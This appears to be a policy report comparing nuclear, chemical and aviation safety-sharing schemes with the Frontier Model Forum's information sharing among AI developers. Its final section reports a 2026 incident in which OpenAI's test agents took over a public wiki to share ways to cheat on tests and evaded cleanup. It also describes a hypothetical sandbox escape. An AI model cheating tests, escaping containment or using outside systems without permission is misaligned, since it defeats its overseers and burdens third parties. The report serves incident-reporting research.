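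In 1991 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections or routinely using them to decide on licences. But GAO also found that in some cases the NRC had not issued a public notice about a safety problem after learning that INPO had already alerted the industry. INPO's private warning reached the plants but not the public. An AI agency might likewise decide not to issue a public notice if it knew the Forum had circulated a warning.

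### INPO's share of the improvement

US nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, US reactors went from producing about 56 percent of their maximum possible output to about 88 percent. Fewer sudden shutdowns are good for safety because each shutdown puts stress on equipment and gives operators a chance to make a mistake. Higher output is weaker evidence of safety, since a plant can raise its output by putting off an inspection.

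Nobody can say with confidence how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no similar non-member plants for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, identify this as a general problem with self-regulation in industries made up of a few large companies. It would apply equally to a study of the Forum.

The NRC also reformed its own rules after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with much of the improvement in plant safety. In the 1990s, many states began to open their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the progress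 of the previous 20 years to the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a shift to risk-based rules, without separating their contributions. Even Jeff Place of INPO said that utility teams deserved most of the credit, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

Rees judged INPO more favourably than the figures alone can support. His interviews are good evidence of how peer pressure worked inside the industry, which an outsider probably couldn't have learned any other way. But they can't show what would have happened if Congress had given the NRC more inspectors and the industry had done nothing.

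### How the regulator could read INPO's reports and the public could not

INPO sends the NRC its reports on plant events on condition that the agency doesn't share them without INPO's consent. In 1982, the NRC answered a request from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, with a letter identifying reports that it held under a memorandum of agreement with INPO. The group asked for INPO's reports again in 1984 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to US government records, and sued when the NRC refused.

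The case depended on an exemption in the Act for commercial information that is "confidential". Under a 1974 precedent, an agency could withhold such information if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting the first condition because it conceded that it could make its licence-holders hand over the reports.

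The D.C. Circuit settled the dispute in favour of secrecy, by seven judges to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The majority kept the old test for information that companies must give the government. For commercial information that companies volunteer, it created an easier test, under which the agency can withhold anything of a kind the supplier would not customarily release to the public. INPO didn't customarily publish its reports, so the NRC could keep them private.

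The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could now conspire to keep information from the public. An agency could decline to use its power to demand information, and companies could then "volunteer" it under a promise of secrecy. They alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in the dissent that the reports would have shown how well the NRC was doing its job, and that the new test let companies make information confidential merely by withholding it for long enough.

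The Supreme Court changed the law again in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about how much stores received in food stamps. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court rejected the 1974 test and saw no good reason to give "confidential" two meanings. Information, whether volunteered or compelled, now counts as confidential at least if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. *Critical Mass* is no longer the governing test, but its main idea, that a supplier's own habit of secrecy matters, now also applies to compulsory reports.

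*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) argues that the 2019 ruling made it easier for companies to hide damaging information, although two later appeal court decisions point to ways of limiting the ruling. A 2016 amendment to FOIA may help, because it requires agencies to release even exempt material unless they can foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that the wider exemption may have the benefit of making companies more willing to give the government information.

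These cases partly answer Meserole's question about whether an agency might have to publish what an AI developer volunteers. A developer that sends CAISI an unpublished jailbreak under a written promise of secrecy has a good claim to protection, provided a court accepts that the information is commercial. Sharing the jailbreak with the Forum first probably wouldn't destroy that claim, since the court treated INPO's reports as private even though INPO had sent them to a whole industry. The answer may differ for state agencies, because each state has its own public records law.

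### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

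Corrosion had been spreading for years at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had warned operators about boric acid in 1988, and French engineers had found a similar leaking nozzle in 1991. Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visited Davis-Besse while the corrosion was spreading but did not stop it. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but after its owner, FirstEnergy, objected, the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC later concluded in its own review that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on relevant operating experience.

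Davis-Besse is an awkward case for anyone who wants to copy INPO. The industry had a channel for warnings, a strong regulator, visits by experts and an insurer with money at stake, yet it missed a hole in the plant's reactor. An earlier incident at the same plant had even held the lesson that operators at Three Mile Island lacked. Staff at Davis-Besse explained away signs such as rust-coloured deposits and clogged air filters, and nobody outside insisted on a proper inspection. The plant stayed shut for two years, and FirstEnergy spent roughly $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. INPO turned its attention to how managers respond to bad news, and in November 2004 it published the *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

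Outside the United States, peer review was weaker. Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, to share lessons and visit one another's plants. No single regulator backed WANO, and its reviewers concentrated on how well staff ran a plant and largely did not question its design. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for.

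WANO's members agreed that October to have each plant reviewed at least every four years instead of about every six, with a follow-up visit in between. They also agreed that reviewers would look at emergency preparedness, the handling of severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design, and would visit companies' head offices as well as their plants. The wider scope matters most for AI, because if a group of developers tests only for dangers it has already listed, its members could all pass one another's reviews and miss the same danger.

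### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view dropped from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that US associations have imposed them on their members only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

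The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s. The code consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. It required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The rule on pollution required "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

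Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody had to check the report. The association could in theory expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it limits how far competitors can penalise one another.

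The Forum's membership conditions are similar in kind, since a developer could meet them with a weak test and a safety review that never delays anything.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because US law has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

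Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one before adding up a plant's emissions. A chemical got more weight if the government treats even a small spill of it as an emergency. A pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, the main ingredient of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

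At the start, members polluted more than non-members of the same size in the same line of business. That alone proves little, because companies with the most to clean up might have joined to get help. It matters more whether members then improved faster, so the estimates below compare their yearly improvement with that of non-members, in standard deviations of relative emissions. A negative number means members improved more slowly. Standard errors are in brackets.

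| Unit compared | Members against non-members | Allowing for fixed differences between companies or plants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
| Plants | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |

The estimates in the middle column are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Those on the right could be due to chance, but they are less precise because they rest on the few companies that joined or left during the period. For companies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.148 to +0.008, so it includes only very small benefits. King and Lenox cautiously concluded that members had not improved faster than nonmembers, and had possibly improved more slowly.

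The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox consider the possibility that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it, which could explain the difference. They also suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because they could point to it when critics asked about their record.

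Their study explains only a small part of the differences in improvement between plants, and members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mainly criticize the simpler comparison for not accounting for why companies joined. If companies that expected trouble cutting pollution were more likely to join, Responsible Care would look worse than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join the programme that would not directly affect the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without otherwise changing that plant's emissions. Using this method,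 they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The method fails if a company applies what it learned from cleaning up one plant to its other plants, and an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants, found mostly no effect. But neither of the two teams, which used different methods, found that the programme reduced pollution.

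Accidents may follow a different pattern. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe earlier research finding that members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. Their own estimates for 1995 to 2010 show no significant difference, perhaps because other companies had caught up. They suggest that following safety rules is in every plant's own interest, which seems a good explanation for the contrast with pollution. An explosion destroys a plant's equipment and kills its workers, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers are likely to be quick to use shared warnings about theft of their models, and slower to spend money on dangers that would mostly hurt other people.

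### Adding outside certification

In 1996 the chemical association tried to make its programme more credible by having companies review one another's management systems. The reviews were not meant to audit companies or identify violations of the law. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, had telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the code required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the reviews had begun, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

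After King and Lenox first published their results, the association defended its record. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its representative as saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme. That work depended on figures that the companies were required to publish.

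Certification seems to have changed little, though it was a reasonable response to the evidence. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after 2005, using data from 821 plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents, though both studies could have missed a small benefit.

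The most likely reason is that auditors certified companies for having a system for setting goals and checking progress, not for keeping emissions below a particular level. US regulation had also come to require much of what the programme did, so auditors had less to improve. An auditor of a frontier developer could likewise confirm that the company has a testing procedure, a responsible manager and complete records, even when its biology test is so easy that it can't identify a dangerous model.

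### Which conditions AI developers share

AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some respects and chemical companies in others.

| Condition | US nuclear operators | US chemical companies | Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Several dozen at first, all in INPO | About 1,500, with 130 to 160 in the programme | Six, with xAI and Chinese developers outside |
| Competition | Weak at first, because most utilities were local monopolies | Strong | Strong |
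| Common fate | One accident could threaten every plant | The public blamed the whole industry | A catastrophe could bring limits on all, but a small failure helps rivals |
| Power behind the body | A regulator that can close plants, and a shared insurer | None within the programme | State reporting laws, but no federal licence to lose and no shared insurer |
| Measures of safety | Unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses, inspection findings | Emissions that companies must report | No agreed measure |

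The condition that most favours the Forum is the small number of developers. Six chief executives could meet in one room, and each would know which of the others had come unprepared. But INPO was able to borrow engineers from other utilities because they hardly competed in its early years, so a company in Ohio lost nothing if one in Georgia learned how it trained its operators. A Google engineer who spent two weeks watching OpenAI test an unreleased model would learn some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. If the Forum wanted visits like INPO's, it would need permanent inspectors who didn't return to a competitor afterwards.

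AI companies also share a reputation less fully than nuclear operators do. King and Lenox distinguish between the danger itself and the damage to an industry's reputation. Fishermen who overfish soon catch less, so they have to address overfishing itself. A chemical company suffers from pollution mainly when the public is angry about it, so its trade association can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. AI developers are closer to the chemical companies, at least until a disaster happens. The Forum's founders were acting on a forecast, whereas nuclear operators founded INPO just after one of their own reactors had melted down.

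The most serious difference is that AI has no insurer or licensing authority. King and Lenox concluded from their comparison with INPO that self-regulation may need penalties controlled by informed outsiders. An AI industry body could expel a member, but the developer could still sell its model the next day. Tougher private penalties, such as an agreement not to supply computing power to an expelled company, would run into antitrust law on boycotts. A mutual insurer would be easier to defend legally, since insurers ordinarily charge more for greater risk. But it would first have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and developers would have to want the insurance or be required to buy it.

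An insurer would also need something to measure. INPO's executives can argue about why a plant shut down four times in a year, but the number of shutdowns is not in dispute. Ranking AI developers in the same way by their scores on dangerous-capability tests could do harm, because a company that tested thoroughly could look worse than one that tested carelessly, and the other companies would then put pressure on the thorough one.

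Developers could more safely start with measures that are harder to distort, such as how many days a company takes to fix a jailbreak after a warning, and whether the same technique still works when someone else tries it a month later. INPO follows up on its own recommendations in much the same way. Companies can use these measures without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, and the Forum could ask for them under its existing arrangement.

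## Confidential incident reports and pooled flight data in aviation

US airlines compete for the same passengers, yet they share a great deal of information about their own mistakes through two confidential systems. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have reported unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight-recorder data and staff reports in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS).

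### How a pilot reports a mistake to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

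The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. It started a reporting programme in 1975, but recognised that people would not trust the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which could not penalise pilots, to receive the reports, and agreed to pay for the work.

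NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report. A pilot who has, for example, descended below the permitted altitude fills in a form with a strip at the top for name and address. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may call the pilot to clarify details. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of reporting, removes everything that could identify anyone, and destroys the original. It adds some of the anonymized reports to a public database.

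If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, but NASA can't order a fix. In one 2023 alert, NASA warned that the FAA's charts for pilots and for controllers showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near the same navigation beacon. The FAA promised to correct the charts.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025). By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports, more than half from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

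Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because it can spare them a penalty. The FAA isn't allowed to use the reports to enforce its rules, but it may learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar. It can then record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally, and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

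### How airlines pool their flight data

Voluntary reports can explain how a mistake happened, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens. ASIAS adds recordings from ordinary flights, including those on which nobody noticed a problem. According to the FAA (2020), the programme began with a few airlines, manufacturers, and government and labour representatives. They first agreed on governance rules, data formats and the removal of identifying details. By 2024 the programme had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

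The private data airlines contribute comes mainly from aircraft recorders and from reports that employees send to their own airline. At each airline, a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews these reports and decides what to fix. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is the neutral operator. It removes identifying details, combines the airlines' data with radar, weather and airport records, and gives participants the results. By the time the National Transportation Safety Board investigated the 2025 collision, the programme had recorder data from more than 32 million flights.

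Since 2010, ASIAS has let airlines compare their own safety data with the combined figures for all participants. Suppose one airline's crews get a warning that they are too close to the ground on 12 of every 10,000 flights, and the figure for all participants is 7. The airline learns that others have found a way to do better, but it doesn't see any individual rival's rate.

The Transportation Department's inspector general (2013) explained that MITRE can use the data only as the ASIAS executive board directs. Under a 2012 memorandum, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates crashes, may request information only about specific US airline accidents. It needs the executive board's approval for each request, and again before it publishes anything it receives.

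Federal rules also protect the employees' reports. If the committee accepts a report, the regulation Part 193 shields it from public disclosure, and nobody can use it as a basis for discipline. The committee must reject reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsehood. Airline staff therefore know the terms before they file a report, whereas INPO, the nuclear industry's body, had to wait for a court to decide whether its reports to the regulator would stay private.

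### How much safer flying became, and why

GAO reported that in 1997 two national commissions recommended cutting the US aviation accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. According to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, an airline association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union had formed a joint safety team that January. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) followed, with the government as a partner. It studies safety data and develops measures that airlines adopt voluntarily.

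FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA does not show how it calculated the figure, and the risk can be measured in several ways. Counting fatal accidents rather than deaths gives a crash that kills one person the same weight as one that kills 200. The starting year also matters, since two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people.

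US flying clearly became much safer, but another measure shows a smaller improvement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen by about 65 percent in ten years, from one in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, but those two rates imply a fall of between 55 and 60 percent.

Besides CAST, the FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities for safer flying, and MITRE (2021) adds better technology for managing air traffic. Warning equipment probably did much to reduce one of the deadliest kinds of accident, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), fewer than 10 percent of the world's commercial jets had lacked a modern terrain-warning system over the previous four years. Commercial jets had ten crashes of this kind in that time, none involving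 an aircraft with a working system.

Flying had also been getting safer around the world for decades. Arnold Barnett found one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in the next decade, and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017, according to MIT News. Many of those passengers flew on airlines that were not involved in CAST.

Pooled flight data can explain very little of the 83 percent, because ASIAS began only in 2007. Its best results came in 2014, when CAST adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident or incident. The FAA also used the data that year to warn airlines about crews taking off without extending the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. Nobody can say how many crashes these actions prevented. CAST and the FAA were responding to signs of danger in routine flights, much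 as AI developers hope to act on the results of safety evaluations.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on an official route that ran under the approach to one of the runways. Even if a helicopter stayed at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet and kept to the east bank, a landing jet could pass only about 75 feet above it.

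The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), collected what various systems had recorded about airplanes and helicopters near the airport before the crash.

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data available to ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically; on 85 of them, less than 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
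| Radar data on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls |
| NASA's public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports of close calls |
| The Army's near-miss system | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were not near-collisions. The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in that period, and the radar data doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance. But the closest encounters, together with the pilots' reports, should have prompted a review of the route. In an April 2024 report, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without warning from controllers, and suggested better separation.

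The warnings failed at several points. ASIAS could have used the radar data to look for close encounters, but it did not actively monitor for them. It relied more on the airliners' collision-warning equipment, which doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below about 900 feet, because too many of those alerts would be false alarms. By that measure, the airport looked better than average, with 13.9 such alerts per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports.

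The Army, whose helicopters used the routes heavily, did not take part in ASIAS. The brigade involved in the crash had no programme for checking its helicopters' flight data, so its commanders could not tell how often crews flew too high. Other helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport's tower proposed moving or closing that part of the route. NTSB chair Homendy told Congress that the FAA repeatedly failed to act on such proposals (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). The FAA also refused to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, arguing that "hotspots" were for aircraft moving on the ground. An automatic FAA system flagged 874 encounters for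 review between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first faults the FAA for putting the route too close to the runway approach, failing to review the route and the available data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations. It also criticises the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. The NTSB lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor. Better sharing would have given the controllers stronger evidence, but someone at the FAA would still have had to accept it.

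### What AI developers could copy

The neutral host is the easiest feature to copy. NASA and MITRE don't run airlines, and neither can suspend a pilot's licence. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers would disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't train models, but it depends on fees from the companies whose results it would hold. An independent research body with secure computers would be closer to MITRE, and could also run hosted tests that keep the questions secret.

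A second feature of ASRS, that it takes reports from individuals, would change the Forum's exchange more. An airline can't stop a pilot from telling NASA about a mistake. The Forum's members share as companies, so a manager who dislikes an evaluation result can withhold it. If testers could report results directly to a neutral host, companies would find it harder to hide them. But testers would need legal protection against claims that they had revealed trade secrets, and a developer with five virology specialists could easily guess which of them had made a report about virology.

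Developers would also need a reason to report. The FAA can reward pilots who report by waiving a penalty such as a licence suspension, but no US federal agency can suspend an AI developer's licence. A state with a reporting law could offer lower fines to companies that report quickly. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union could improve its AI incident rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. It also warns that companies tend to suppress reports, and regulators to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate. The Washington collision supports this warning, since the FAA had approved the helicopter route, ran the tower and held most of the data.

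The flight recorder may be the most useful example for safety evaluations to follow. It runs on every flight, so airlines don't choose which flights to record. Developers could similarly agree to send a host the result of every run of certain tests, good or bad.

### Six developers are too few to hide among

Removing names protects a pilot or a bank in FS-ISAC because each belongs to a large group, but it gives little protection to one developer among six. A host could also remove the technical details that identify the sender, but another developer might then be unable to repeat the test. NASA can destroy its original reports because the lesson is usually about a human mistake that anyone can understand from a summary. A jailbreak may work only with its exact wording, so an AI host would have to keep the technical record and delete only the sender's identity.

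In a small group, an average can also reveal a single developer's result. Suppose six developers run the same safeguard test, and attacks succeed against their models 20 percent of the time on average. The next quarter, one developer drops out, the other five get the same results as before, and the average falls to 16 percent. Anyone can calculate the missing developer's result: 6 × 20 − 5 × 16 = 40 percent.

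Rounding would hide little with only six participants. If the host rounded both averages to the nearest whole percent, the calculation would be off by at most 5.5 percentage points (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5). With 45 participants, the number of airlines in ASIAS, the error could be as large as 44.5 points, which would make the answer almost worthless.

The host could reduce the problem by telling each developer only whether it was in the better or worse half. That would reveal less about rivals, but a developer in the worse half wouldn't know how far behind it was. INPO avoids this difficulty by showing chief executives one another's ratings, which AI developers would probably resist.

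The usefulness of such a comparison also depends on who is in the group and what the test measures. If all six developers had weak safeguards against a new kind of attack, each could match the average and believe it was safe. If the test left out that attack, as the airliners' alarms left out the lowest altitudes, even the best score would be little evidence of safety.

### Near misses without a definition

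Aviation has measured the distance between aircraft for decades, yet the NTSB found that the FAA had no standard measure of "too close". The choice of limits greatly changes the count. The Washington radar data contained 15,214 events under the wider limits and 85 under the narrower ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition and publish a database of close encounters.

AI developers have more work to do on defining incidents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that it was unclear which model behaviours would count as one. In a hypothetical test, a developer runs a model 1,000 times in a sealed computing environment. The model looks for a way out in 50 runs, finds one in 8, and uses it in 2. The developer could reasonably report 50, 8 or 2 near misses. If its rivals used different definitions, one model could look 25 times as dangerous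 as another with the same results.

Aviation also has specialists who investigate why incidents happen. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that databases of AI incidents lack such investigators and cover many unrelated industries. Without an investigation, a host might count two escapes as the same problem even though a skilful model caused one and a badly built test caused the other.

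### Models that change within months

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet in the Washington collision, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear in the ASIAS results. That delay mattered little for a helicopter route that controllers had worried about since 2013. The same delay would matter much more to an AI developer, which might test a model in January and see the comparison in June, when it was already preparing to replace the model.

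Aircraft of the same type fly for decades, so airlines can gather evidence from millions of similar flights. A new AI model has almost no record, and results from its predecessor may not apply to it. A host that ran the tests itself could return scores within days, but it would still have few models to compare.

For a dangerous jailbreak, developers would do better to copy NASA's alerts, which don't require enough cases to show a trend. The slower, pooled comparison suits practices that continue from one model to the next, such as how many hours a developer spends on elicitation or how many days it takes to fix a reported flaw.

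## Outside checks on a private channel

If a frontier developer told Congress that it had warned its rivals about a dangerous jailbreak, nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum could check, because the Forum publishes no record of what each member sends, when it sends it or what the recipients do about it. Outsiders therefore depend on journalists, laws that force disclosure, and investigators whom a company chooses to let in. All three played a part in 2026, after OpenAI's agents took over a public website.

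### The German wiki

In September 2026 the public learned that AI agents that OpenAI was testing had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for software developers that anyone could edit. The agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on the tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it on 4 September, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

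A timeline on programmer Simon Willison's blog starts on 24 May, when the agents began posting lists of links. A human moderator cleaned up the site on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When pages began to disappear in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies whose names started with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

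Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known about the incident. Satter, reporting for Reuters, writes that company officials learned of it weeks before the story and kept it quiet. At the time they were dealing with a July attack by another group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) suggests that OpenAI knew "many months before". That is too long, because the agents had started posting less than four months before the story appeared. OpenAI may have known for ten weeks. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down, and if so, someone there knew by then. But the agents came back in July, so the June test may just have ended.

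OpenAI has not said when it found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI publicly called the episode a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases it had already disclosed. It added that AI developers still lacked a "clear standard for how to report misalignment", CTech reported. By contrast, it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, because only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company. But DseWiki did not belong to OpenAI either, and its moderator had to clean up after the agents.

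Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about other incidents. In its reply, according to the Office of Representative Casar, the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them. If the footnote referred to the wiki, only someone who already knew about the wiki could have recognized the reference.

Neither OpenAI nor the Forum appears to have said whether OpenAI told the other members. OpenAI could have told them under the information-sharing agreement, since the Forum includes acting autonomously among its capabilities of concern, but nothing obliged it to. A warning in June would have been useful because Anthropic and Google also test large numbers of agents and could have searched their logs for agents writing to public websites. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI warned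 them, and so behaved better than the press coverage implies, or whether the exchange failed in a case that was well suited to it.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers which cases OpenAI will report, how it will decide, and what each report will contain. This is a real improvement on reporting such behaviour in a footnote, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI could narrow it after an embarrassing incident.

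### What developers must disclose by law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require some disclosure, but most information about incidents goes to officials.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
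| What the public can read | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What a developer may redact | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar material | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
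| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

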